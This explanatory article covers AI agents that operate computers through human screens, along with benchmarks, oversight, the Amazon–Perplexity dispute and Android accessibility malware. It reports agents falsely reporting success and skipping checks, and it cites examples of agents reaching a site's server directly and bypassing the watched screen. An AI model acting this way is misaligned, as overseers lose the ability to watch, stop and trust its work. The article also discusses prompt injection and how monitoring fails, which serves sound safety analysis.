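# Risks of AI agents that operate computers through interfaces designed for humans

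## How software operates a screen made for people

A screen-driven agent is an AI system that operates a computer the way a person does. A language model receives a picture or text description of the screen and responds with clicks, taps and keystrokes, which ordinary software carries out in a browser, on a desktop or on a phone. Nearly every program has a screen, but only some have an interface meant for other programs, so a screen-driven agent can in principle do most of what people do at a keyboard. This reach also brings risks, since the agent usually works inside the user's own accounts. It may misread a page, report success on a task it has botched, or mistake text on a page for an instruction from its user, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

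The main alternative to operating a screen is a structured API (application programming interface), which is made for software and has named operations, typed arguments and defined replies. The choice between the two affects safety as well as convenience, and some of the evidence is older than AI agents. It comes from phone malware that misused accessibility features and from office bots that repeated a clerk's clicks, both of which operated screens made for people.

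### Positions, selectors and office bots

The crudest way to automate a screen is to have a script click at fixed pixel coordinates. If the window opens somewhere else, or a banner pushes the form down, the click lands on whatever is now in that spot. A selector is sturdier because it identifies an element, such as the button labelled "Save", the field with a particular internal identifier, or the third cell of the second row, and the script clicks that element wherever it is. Selectors based on labels or identifiers still work if the window moves, but they may fail if a developer renames the button. A loosely written selector can also match two elements, and the script may click the wrong one. With either method, the script doesn't understand the page and performs each step only because the previous one has finished.

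Robotic process automation, or RPA, is the commercial form of this technique. An RPA bot is a script that repeats fixed steps in the interfaces of office software, such as copying a policy number from the claims system, pasting it into a spreadsheet, and moving to the next row. Firms bought these bots because much of their old software had no API. An insurer might keep its records in a decades-old mainframe system that staff could use only through a terminal screen, and replacing that system or adding an API could take years and require programmers who were hard to find. A bot needed a login and an exact description of what the clerk did, but no changes to the old system. However, it depended on the screens staying the same, which nobody had guaranteed, and such bots turned out to break easily, sometimes without raising an alarm.

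### The accessibility tree

Screen readers, such as TalkBack on Android, VoiceOver on Apple's devices and NVDA on Windows, help blind people use a device by speaking the contents of the screen aloud or sending them to a braille display. They need those contents as text, so operating systems provide an accessibility API, through which assistive software can read what other programs show. The software reads the accessibility tree, a machine-readable list of the elements on the screen with their text, type, position and state. For instance, a tick box for a newsletter appears in the tree as a tick box, with its label, its position and whether it is ticked.

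The accessibility API lets a program act inside other apps as well as read them, because some people cannot hold a mouse or touch a screen accurately. They may control a device with a switch, a head tracker or their voice, and the assistive software then has to press the buttons for them in whichever app they have open.

Android and iOS keep apps apart. By default, a weather app cannot read what a banking app displays or press its buttons. The accessibility API is a deliberate exception, because a screen reader that worked only in apps whose makers had agreed to cooperate would leave its user unable to use the rest. On Android, the user allows this by granting an app the accessibility permission in the phone's settings, and malware authors soon learned to ask for the same permission. Apple gives ordinary iPhone apps no equivalent. Windows, which was developed before this kind of separation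 was normal, has long let desktop programs read one another's windows with few restrictions.

The accessibility tree gives an AI agent the exact text on the screen and a name for each control, and the model doesn't have to guess where a button's edges are. But the tree's quality depends on the labels that developers supply. A chart, a game or a remote desktop may appear as one large unnamed rectangle, and if an icon has no label, the agent can't tell from the tree what it does.

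### Screenshots and the agent's loop

A model that can interpret images needs no labels and no cooperation from the application. It gets a screenshot, works out what is on it, and names a point to click. This is the most general method, since it works on anything a person could see, but for years it was clumsy. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses *AppAgent*, an early system for operating smartphones, as an example of how a model can identify the right element and still fail because its aim is slightly off. Aim has improved a great deal. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right element in dense professional software, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%.

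Real systems combine these methods. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents work in OSWorld, the best-known test environment for desktop agents. The agent receives screenshots, accessibility trees or screenshots with marked elements, and returns mouse and keyboard actions until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use offers a similar choice between screenshots and page text with named controls. It also offers a third option, recommended for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model writes short programs that operate the interface. These programs can contain loops and conditions, so a single reply from the model may produce a dozen clicks, with no check of the screen between them unless the program includes one.

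Suppose a user asks an agent to change the delivery address on her account with an online shop. The harness, the software around the model, takes a screenshot of the shop's front page and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with an action, a click on "Account". The harness performs the click, waits for the page to load and sends the model a new screenshot. This one shows a menu, and the model picks "Addresses". The next page lists two addresses, home and work, and the model has to infer which one the user meant. It opens the form beside one of them, replaces the street and postcode, and presses "Save". The shop's site then suggests a tidied-up version of the address in a pop-up box, and the model accepts it. The last screenshot shows "Address updated" in green, so the agent tells the user the job is done.

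That takes perhaps ten or twelve rounds of observing, choosing and acting, and something can go wrong in each. The model may pick the wrong address of the two. A cookie notice may cover the button. The tidied-up address may be missing the flat number. The screen may not show whether an order already on its way will go to the new address.

The same job takes one call through a structured API. The agent names the operation, such as "update address", and supplies the customer's number, the entry to replace and the new street, town and postcode, each in its own field. The shop's server checks who is calling and whether the postcode has a valid form, then returns either the address as stored or an error. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the agent literature up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) consider this the most legible way for an agent to act, because the service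 can authenticate the caller, validate the request and keep a record of it. The server can also check scope, the set of operations and data that the caller's credential permits. A credential could allow only address changes. The logged-in browser, by contrast, lets the agent do anything the account holder can do there, including ordering a sofa on the stored card. This is an example of ambient authority, the power an agent inherits from the account or machine it runs on, whether or not its task needs it.

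An API call can still be wrong. If an agent confuses a user's home and work entries, it will send a well-formed request to overwrite the wrong one, and the server will accept it. Most shops also don't offer their customers an API, so an agent can't use this method there.

### Products and scores in late 2026

Screen-driven agents are now ordinary commercial products. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as commercial examples and OpenClaw as an open-source one. All three also manage files and write code, so the screen is only one of the ways they can act. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and install software, among other tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the November successors, which bring computer use to ChatGPT Work, Codex and the company's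 API. The sales argument is similar to the one for RPA. In *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, Franzen (2026) reported for VentureBeat that the model navigates software much as a person does, so developers need not build an API integration for every application it uses.

How well agents perform depends heavily on the test. The original *OSWorld* benchmark has 369 computer tasks. According to Zhu and Cai, the best agent in the first study completed under 12.2% of them, while humans completed 72.4%. By August 2026, agents had passed that human score on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists the top system at 90.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which used neither an accessibility tree nor actions written as code, at 86.0%.

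The tasks behind those numbers are short. According to XLANG Lab, which built both benchmarks, the median task in the older one takes a person about two minutes and an agent roughly 30 steps, and most tasks stay within one or two applications. Once models could reliably find and press the right control, they had few other ways to fail. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* similarly describes AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, as saturated for specialised agents on simple tasks in a single app.

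OSWorld 2.0 (OSWorld-V2) appeared in June 2026 with 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent must follow a tutorial, operate an old reimbursement portal, find the correct amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task, and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. XLANG Lab found that the agents mostly handled individual clicks well but dropped constraints, missed information that came in mid-task, guessed where they should have asked, and skipped checks. Under 7% of their effort went into finding and fixing their own errors.

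The scoring is also stricter. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and Epoch AI explains that a task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes. Companies prefer to advertise the partial score, which is much higher and not comparable with the 20.6%.

In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) cited the 20.6% as evidence for its title. The best figure has since more than doubled. In early December, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.33% of tasks fully completed. Snorkel AI helped to build the benchmark, but its page is not the official leaderboard, which had not changed between 25 June and early September, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Snorkel AI's page also lists Opus 5 a second time, at the same effort setting, with 31.43%,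 and does not explain the gap. One reason may be that the benchmark's June and August releases have different tasks and grading. Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks published results, calls mixing the releases the main trap in reading those results.

| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original June test | *OSWorld 2.0* |
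| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Best of two entries at maximum effort | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | none given | 72.6% | Subset that works without internet access | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none given | 69.2% | Subset that works without internet access | Steel.dev |

On office work that takes a person an hour or two, the best published agents complete somewhat under half of the tasks without a fault. This is a rough estimate from the rows, which do not form a ranking. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are not on Snorkel AI's OSWorld 2.0 board. Snorkel AI lists them at 47.5% and 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, a larger set of professional tasks that agents carry out through both screens and a command line.

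In the Opus 5 row, 44.33% of tasks earned full marks and the average score over all tasks was 77.67%, so the tasks that the agent did not complete earned about 60% on average. A failed run is therefore often more than half done, with a form partly filled in or a claim submitted with one wrong figure, which is harder to notice than an agent stuck on the first page.

It is also not certain how much of this work happens on the screen. Steelman Labs examined runs of the new benchmark and found that GPT-5.5 had booked a hotel room by contacting the site's server directly instead of using the booking page, and that GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model had bought a train ticket the same way. The company is a startup promoting its own, more visual approach, and its claim that agents bypassed the screen in most tasks rests on a handful of published examples. The examples still matter for anyone supervising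 such an agent, because an agent that leaves the screen this way produces no clicks for a person to watch. It is also using a channel that the site's owner never offered to agents, without the documentation or separate credentials that a proper structured API would have.

### What oversight means

Overseeing an agent means being able to limit its actions beforehand, see and stop them as they happen, and reconstruct and attribute them afterwards. The address change shows what each part requires.

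Developers can set limits in advance on what an agent is able to do, even if other safeguards fail. With an API, the limit might be a credential that gives access only to addresses. With a screen, the limits usually apply to the whole session. OpenAI's guide advises developers to use a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, restrict network access and keep passwords out of anything the model can read. These restrictions keep the agent away from the user's bank but do little to stop it from clicking the shop's "Buy now" button, unless the developer also blocks particular clicks.

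To monitor and interrupt an agent, a person or another program must be able to follow what it is doing and act before it causes damage. The same guide tells developers to ask for approval before the agent makes changes, and its demonstration booking page lets the user watch the browser, take over, hand back control or stop the run. People may not be able to use such controls well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, which is a long time for someone to supervise, and Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

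Reconstructing the error afterwards requires knowing the previous address, what the page displayed when the agent pressed "Save", and what the shop stored. Without that, nobody can reliably correct the error, and Zhu and Cai count safe recovery among the conditions for giving an agent more freedom to act. Attribution, a separate matter, means identifying who made the change. If the agent worked in the user's logged-in browser, the shop's records will normally show a change made by the user. An API call can carry the agent's own credential if the shop issues one and the agent's owner hasn't given the agent the user's credential instead.

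## Three views on letting AI agents work through screens

Since 2025, researchers, software companies and civil-liberties groups have argued about whether AI agents should operate software through screens made for people. Some want agents to use structured APIs, and to use the screen only when nothing else works. Others defend screen use because it lets agents operate software that has no API, and lets users choose their own agents without asking the app's owner. A few researchers consider the interface less important than what an agent is authorized to do and what effects it can cause. Hardly anyone holds only one of these views, and the companies that sell agents combine them.

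### Structured APIs first, the screen as a last resort

The API-first argument starts from the fact that, as in the address change, a server can limit, check and log a named operation but normally can't tell an agent's click from the customer's own.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, a comparison from Microsoft, that APIs are easier to secure than graphical interfaces. A service can give each API operation its own authentication, access rules and request limit. An agent working through a screen may stumble on a control that performs a privileged or destructive action, and it is hard to write security rules for mouse movements and keystrokes. They also expect agents to make fewer mistakes with APIs, because one call replaces a chain of steps in which errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from an error, it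 will finish a 20-step task correctly only about two-thirds of the time.

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), of McGill University and the Mila institute in Quebec, go further in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*. They think it misguided to make agents use the web as people do. A screenshot omits whatever the page hides, such as the choices in a closed drop-down menu. The page's full internal structure, from which the browser draws what the user sees, includes those choices but also a lot of detail the agent doesn't need. It can exceed a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and vendors charge for. At a 2025 price of two dollars per million tokens, a 20-step task could cost about $40 in the worst case, which explains why Lù and colleagues don't think better models are a sufficient answer.

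Their alternative is an Agentic Web Interface, which a website would offer to agents alongside its pages for people. It would use the same high-level actions on every site and give the agent a condensed description of the page. The site's owner could let agents do more than its existing API allows but less than a human customer may do. For example, an agent might have no access to the customer's card number and need her explicit confirmation before deleting her account. Agents could also wait in a queue at busy times so that they didn't slow the site down for people. Lù and colleagues offer no prototype because they think many parties should design the interface together. They therefore compare screens already in use with an interface that nobody had yet built.

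Others have since made more concrete proposals. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) presents VOIX, a framework that lets a website declare what agents may do there. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) contains fifteen proposals based on the principle that an agent acts as a person's proxy. Site owners would introduce the changes in phases and keep the web for human users running throughout.

People who favour structured interfaces often acknowledge problems with existing APIs. Lù and colleagues concede that web APIs cover far fewer actions than web pages and that developers control them tightly and may refuse frequent requests. They also warn about internal APIs, the private channels that connect a site's pages to its server. An agent that uses one with a powerful key can bypass the password prompt and the two-factor check. Zhu and Cai add that a series of permitted calls can produce a result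 that no policy would allow. Some calls also take effect every time they are sent, so an agent that retries after a lost reply could pay a bill twice.

The API-first view depends on assumptions about services as well as agents. Services must offer the operations users need, with credentials that permit only those operations. Each operation's name must accurately describe what it does, and someone must be able to read the log and act on it. Evidence that services issue all-or-nothing credentials would count heavily against this view. So would evidence that agents send wrong but valid API calls about as often as they make wrong clicks, and that people are no more likely to notice the wrong calls.

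### The case for the screen

Several parties argue for letting agents work through screens, for different reasons. The simplest reason is that an agent using the screen can try any control that a person could use. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent limited to APIs cannot use a feature that the developer left out of the API, and that makers of mobile apps often restrict outside access to keep control of their own ecosystems. Google makes a similar argument to Android developers. It is building a framework that lets its assistant, Gemini, operate apps already on the user's phone without the apps' developers writing any code. It is starting with selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea.

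Defenders of screen-based agents also value screens because people can read them. Zhang and colleagues favor APIs for security but screens for transparency. They note that an API agent often works out of sight, so the user learns the outcome without knowing which operations produced it. When an agent clicks and types in view, the user can follow each step and intervene. A customer who knows her own shop account can see that the agent has opened the wrong address, but she might not understand a log of API calls.

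Screens also contain confirmation steps built for people, such as an order review page or a password prompt, and an agent that uses the same pages meets the same checks. In court papers quoted by PPC Land, the AI company Perplexity stressed that its shopping assistant requires a further manual authorisation from the user before a purchase. A user who isn't already logged in must log in the normal way. Lù and colleagues prefer interfaces made for agents, but their warning about powerful API keys supports this argument.

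These checks protect the user only if a person answers them. If the agent can press "Confirm" itself, the review page is just another step for it to complete. Visibility likewise helps only if someone is watching and the agent acts on the same content the user sees.

### App owners as gatekeepers

The owner of an API decides who can use it, while an agent that works through the screen can use the user's own login. If agents could use only official APIs, a shop could admit its own assistant and block competitors' assistants. Amazon's case against Perplexity has made this question of access the most public part of the debate.

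Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant. According to the court's opinion, as reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Amazon repeatedly asked Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and then sued. Perplexity accused Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site* quotes the company's broader claim that Amazon was denying people the "right to hire labor". On this view, the agent is an employee whom the customer sends to the shop, and the shop should not decide whom the customer employs.

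Perplexity also argued that when someone visits Amazon using its Comet browser, Perplexity is no more the visitor than Apple is when someone uses Safari, according to court papers quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court*. Amazon replied that an agent does more than a browser that passively displays pages, and noted that Perplexity had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

The fullest defence of users' choice is *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, filed it with the browser maker Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against breaking into computers. EFF argued that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies "veto power" over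 how the public uses their websites. Under that reading, a site could also forbid password managers and screen readers, because they too stand between the user and the page.

EFF also considered the companies' incentives. Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon, while an independent agent can compare prices across shops. Companies have used the same law against comparison services for decades. EFF cites an estimate that suppressing comparisons of air fares cost US consumers $7.3 billion a year. Mozilla's *Anti-hacking laws should not be used to lock up the open internet* gives a similar reason for joining the brief, that security laws should not restrict how people want to use the internet. Both groups were arguing about who gets to decide how people use it, and neither claimed that an agent which clicks is safer than one which calls an API.

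Amazon's objections were partly about security. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet deliberately avoided identifying itself as an AI agent, which interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage risks. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. EFF says in its brief that the user's password stays on her device and never reaches Perplexity's servers. Both claims can be true, since Amazon was describing what the terms permit and EFF was describing what the software does. Amazon's commercial complaint was that Comet made the shopping experience worse by not offering customers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery.

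The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, supported Amazon on permission, arguing that users cannot "pass along" their right to enter password-protected areas once the site's owner has told the third party to stay out. The hired-assistant comparison is weaker here, because a customer's account gives her access on the shop's terms.

In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction, an early order that barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that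 the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

The decision stops short of establishing a right to bring one's own agent. Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers, and EFF notes that Amazon may have other claims against Perplexity. Companies can also block agents by technical means. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had shut Meta's agent, Muse, out of its store and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. An agent that identifies itself helps the shop manage risk but is also easier to block. Disclosure is a separate question from the choice of interface, because an agent could use the screen and still identify itself.

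The case for screens thus assumes that agents can still use services through them when the owners object. If owners can block screen-driven agents as easily as they can refuse an API key, screens give users little independence. The case would also be weaker if supervisors could not follow what agents do on a screen, or if agents routinely answered confirmation prompts meant for people. The gatekeeper argument would be much weaker if large services offered APIs on equal terms to any agent a customer chose.

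### Authority before interface

People who put authority first think that assessing an agent's risk should start with what it is authorized to do, not with the interface it uses. Suppose one company gives an agent an administrator's key to its payment API, and another gives an agent a fresh browser that isn't logged in to anything. Someone who generally prefers APIs would rank the first agent as safer, even though it can empty an account and the second can do little more than read public web pages.

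Zhu and Cai give this view its most developed form. They describe agents along three dimensions that do not depend on how an agent operates a computer. Authority ranges from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions that a person approves, to making changes directly. Persistence is how long the agent's goals, memory and credentials last, including whether it can still act after the original task has ended. Environmental coupling is where the agent's actions take effect, such as in a test copy that researchers can reset or in a live bank account, which the agent can reach with a short API call as well as with a click.

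A model's ability is separate from its access, since a weak model may hold broad credentials. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system which runs only approved procedures, behind safety interlocks, may deserve more trust than a seemingly less consequential agent with unrestricted access to networks and credentials. They would widen an agent's powers only where evidence shows that its authority is limited and that people can trace its actions, detect failures, recover from them and stay in control. They call this principle justified delegation and present it as a guide for judgement rather than a calculable score.

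In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) apply similar reasoning to permissions, so that actions with the same effect fall under the same policy whichever interface the agent uses.

All this assumes that the people who deploy an agent know what it can do. An employee's account may have accumulated permissions over ten years, and there may be no list of them. The deployers must also be able to enforce limits outside the model, because a model that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand its restrictions.

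It is harder to assume that the system enforcing those limits can tell what an action will do before it happens. A button marked "Confirm" may save a draft on one page and send money on the next. Zhu and Cai acknowledge that what a click means depends on the window layout, timing and state that the screen does not show, and they find it easier to check a policy against a typed call. The interface is therefore part of the authority problem, at least for anyone who wants to authorise individual actions rather than whole sessions.

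Researchers could test how much the interface matters by giving the same agent the same account, permissions and tasks through both interfaces. If the agent caused similar harm either way, and supervisors caught its errors equally often, that would support the authority-first view. A large difference would show that the interface has effects of its own.

### How developers combine the views

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts APIs first in its own product. Its March 2026 announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, promised that Claude would use "the most precise tool first". According to the company's help page, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, a ready-made link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there isn't one, it may try a browser, and after that it operates the desktop. Anthropic's reasons are speed and reliability: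 fetching Slack messages through the connector takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer and goes wrong more often.

The safety advice on the same page is mostly about what Claude is allowed to do. Anthropic warns that there is no sandbox, or protective barrier, between Claude and the user's applications. Claude asks for permission before using each app, and users can block apps entirely, but these limits can fail. A link that Claude clicks in an email program may open Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Anthropic can prevent Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening.

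Google combines the views in another way. It offers AppFunctions, a structured interface to Android apps, and uses screen automation to reach apps without that integration. The automation runs in the background, but users can supervise it through a live view of the screen or take over by hand. Google also designed Gemini to alert them before sensitive steps such as a purchase.

OpenAI shows in its developer guide that a screen can have some of an API's restrictions. In one exercise, the software around the model accepts only screenshots and left clicks inside the boundaries of a single control. It checks the control's position again just before clicking, in case the page has moved since the click was approved. OpenAI also tells developers to expose only the operations a task needs and to check the saved result before reporting success. Clicks can therefore be limited, but the developer of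 the exercise knows in advance what the control does, and developers rarely know this when an agent uses unfamiliar websites.

A function that looks like an API may also depend on the screen. Zhang and colleagues describe wrappers that give an old accounting program an API-like function for generating a report for a given date range. The caller uses a named operation with typed arguments, but a script may still be working through the program's menus to carry it out. If a redesign moves those menus, the call can fail just as any other screen automation can.

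Most of these combinations use the screen as a fallback, which can leave the two routes with unequal controls. Zhang and colleagues imagine a bank that checks a customer's credit score through a secure API, then updates its customer records by clicking through a web page because no suitable API exists. The bank has strict controls on reading the score but possibly much weaker ones on changing the records. Zhu and Cai accept using the screen as a fallback when the API comes first, provided that the same policy and the same record of actions cover both routes. Otherwise, an agent refused by the API could try the screen instead.

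### Where the views part

Screen-driven agents need much the same power that phone malware gained through the accessibility permission. People who prefer APIs can see that malware as a warning against giving any program such broad access. Defenders of screen-driven agents can answer that criminals wrote the malware to rob its victims, whereas users choose an agent to help them, and that screen readers have long used the same power for good. How far the comparison holds depends on whether the harm came from the attackers' intentions or from how much one permission allowed. Indirect prompt injection makes this distinction less clear, because it may let an outsider redirect an agent that the user installed in good faith.

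There is a similar disagreement about the silent failures of office bots, in which a run produces a wrong result but reports success or raises no alarm. A bot programmed to copy the third column will copy the wrong data if someone inserts a new column before it. An AI agent can read the headings, and may detect that it is about to copy a phone number into a price field. It may also misread the page and then confidently report success. XLANG Lab's finding that agents skip checks gives some reason to doubt that they will catch such errors. Zhu and Cai want evidence of success that doesn't come from the model's own account, whichever interface it used. The important measures are how often agents catch their errors and how often they report success when they have failed.

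The views also differ on supervision. Those who defend the screen expect people to follow clicks more easily than API calls, while those who prefer APIs put more trust in records that the service keeps and software can search. The two sides are partly talking about different moments, since watching helps people stop an action in progress and a log helps them explain it later. But watching the screen helps little if the agent works in a background window, as Claude does by default on recent Macs, or acts faster than a person can read. Zhu and Cai warn that people get used to approval prompts, misunderstand the risk or approve whatever the agent recommends with confidence.

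The last dispute is whether structured APIs have, in practice, the benefits their supporters expect from a well-designed one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. According to Zhu and Cai, it makes tools easier to find and call but does not establish that a tool is safe, that its server is trustworthy or that the agent has only the access it needs. An agent with an overly broad API credential poses much the same problem as one in a logged-in browser, except that the user may never see what it is doing. The API-first case is therefore strongest where services issue narrow credentials and keep usable logs, and how many do so is an empirical question.

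## How malware used the accessibility permission

Criminals have used the accessibility permission to operate other people's Android phones for most of the past decade. They have rarely needed a flaw in Android, because the accessibility API worked as its designers intended. They only had to persuade a phone's owner to turn it on for a malicious app.

### Why one permission was enough

Android normally requires apps to request permissions separately. An app needs one permission to read text messages and another to use the microphone, and for each request the system shows a dialog box where the owner can allow or refuse. An app with the accessibility permission can read that box and press "Allow" itself, so once the owner grants that permission, the app can give itself many others.

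On 26 November 2026, Taiwan's police described a trojan they had found on some phones belonging to people whose bank accounts had been emptied. A trojan is malware that poses as a useful app, in this case one for watching short dramas. 張 (2026) reported in the Newtalk news article *裝「假黃果短劇App」中招！上百人網銀遭盜轉千萬* that once the owner had granted the accessibility permission, the trojan obtained 12 further kinds of authorisation within tens of seconds. These included access to text messages, the camera and the microphone, as well as device administration, which can let an app lock or wipe the phone. An overlay covered the screen while this happened.

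The criminals could then watch and operate the phone remotely, record passwords, and read or delete text messages, according to *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026), the community news site anoni.net's summary of the police announcement. Access to the messages matters because many banks confirm a transfer by texting a one-time code, which is meant to show that whoever knows the password is also holding the phone. A thief who controls the phone remotely can read the code as it arrives, without holding the phone.

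These attacks depend on the owner turning the permission on, and the people who write the trojans put effort into the request. The Taiwanese trojan kept showing tutorial screens until the owner gave in. Another trojan from 2026 used the pretext of fixing a "network restriction" or offered money. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, advises treating a request for accessibility access as a critical warning sign if the app came from outside an official store. That is sensible advice for most people, but an app for someone who steers her phone with a head tracker has to make the same request, and the system's settings page looks much the same in both cases.

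### The warnings of 2014 and 2017

An early academic study, *A11y Attacks* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2014; "a11y" is short for "accessibility"), examined the accessibility features of Windows, Ubuntu Linux, iOS and Android. It found twelve attacks that got past the systems' defences, including the isolation between apps on iOS and Android. Assistive software gives every program a second route for input and another for output, and the four systems checked these routes less carefully than the ordinary ones. Jang and colleagues did not expect better programming alone to solve this, because the designers of accessibility features have to trade security against compatibility, usability and cost.

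*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) examined what an Android app could do with both the accessibility permission and the permission to draw overlays. Security researchers already considered each permission risky. Together they let an app control both what the user saw and what the phone did, so she might believe she was doing one thing while her taps did another. The researchers tried their attacks on 20 people, and none of them suspected anything. The sample was small, and even if the participants were typical users, the result would be compatible with about 14% of people noticing, though a detection rate that low would be hard to rely on as a defence.

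The same team also had no difficulty getting a test app that requested both permissions into Google's official store. They reported the weaknesses to Google, but most remained when the paper was published because they came from Android's design and no single bug fix would remove them.

Both papers described attacks that the researchers had built themselves. The attacks showed what the permission allowed, but not whether criminals would find such attacks worth the effort.

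### From stolen passwords to transfers on the victim's phone

FluBot began to spread in late 2020. According to Europol, the European Union's police agency, people received a text message about a parcel or a voicemail, with a link to an app. The app asked for the accessibility permission, which FluBot's operators used to steal logins for banking apps and cryptocurrency accounts and to disable the phone's built-in protections. FluBot spread quickly because it also collected victims' contacts so that they would receive the same kind of message. Dutch police took over its infrastructure in May 2022. When Europol announced in June that an investigation involving eleven countries had brought the network down, it was still trying to identify FluBot's operators.

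If a thief uses a stolen password to log in from his own computer, the bank may notice the unfamiliar device and block the payment or call the customer. In on-device fraud, the thief avoids this by making the transfer in the banking app on the victim's phone. The bank already recognizes that phone, so its usual warning signs are missing. Trend Micro's *Stealthy Android Malware MMRat Carries Out Bank Fraud Via Fake App Stores* describes a trojan of this kind, which had targeted people in Southeast Asia since June 2023 and let its operators commit bank fraud by controlling the phone remotely.

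With remote control, a criminal has to carry out each theft by hand. A script can do the work unattended, but someone has to write it for the particular banking app. Analysts had long known the trojan Cerberus as a tool for stealing logins, with 89 target apps. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *DVa*, found that Cerberus could also fetch extra code for 12 more apps. For one of them, the American banking app Chime, they traced how this code could open the transfer page, fill in the recipient and the amount, and send the money. Technically, this is very close to an RPA bot, and it depends on the bank keeping the right button and page where the script expects them.

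In the Taiwanese case, police received more than 100 reports between September and 21 November 2026 of transfers that account holders knew nothing about. The losses exceeded NT$17.42 million (roughly half a million US dollars), or about NT$170,000 per report if the count was close to 100. 周 (2026), in *黃果、紅果假追劇App藏木馬！睡夢中也能盜存款 刑事局拆解手法*, reported for NOWnews that the victims were customers of 18 banks, one securities firm and three electronic payment companies. This range of institutions makes it more likely that the weak point was the customers' phones than one bank's app.

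The total covers every report, but the police found the malicious app on only some of the phones they examined, so the total does not measure what the trojan stole. In other cases, somebody had logged in to the account from an unknown device, which is the older kind of theft. Some victims said the money left their accounts between late evening and early morning and that they received no one-time codes in those hours. The trojan can delete text messages, but *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* notes that the police did not say whether this explains the missing codes.

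### What DVa measured

Xu and colleagues give the most detailed count of malware that uses the accessibility permission. They started from the malware itself, whereas police reports start from victims who noticed a loss.

A modern trojan may contain very little of its attack code when it arrives. It checks which apps are on the phone and fetches the code for attacking a particular bank's app only if that app is installed. An analyst who runs the trojan on an empty test phone may therefore see nothing happen. DVa, which Xu and colleagues built, solves this by making a test phone appear to have about 37,000 popular apps, drawn from the most used in 92 countries. It records which apps the malware looks for, traces the code that this triggers, and works out what the code would do in each app.

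DVa ran 9,850 malware samples on five Google Pixel 3 phones. The samples, all of which requested the accessibility permission, were collected between August and December 2022 from VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files. DVa found that the malware targeted 215 apps, with an average of 13.9 distinct abuse routines per app, each written for that app's own screens. Banking apps were the most common target, with 3,579 samples, followed by cryptocurrency apps with 1,130.

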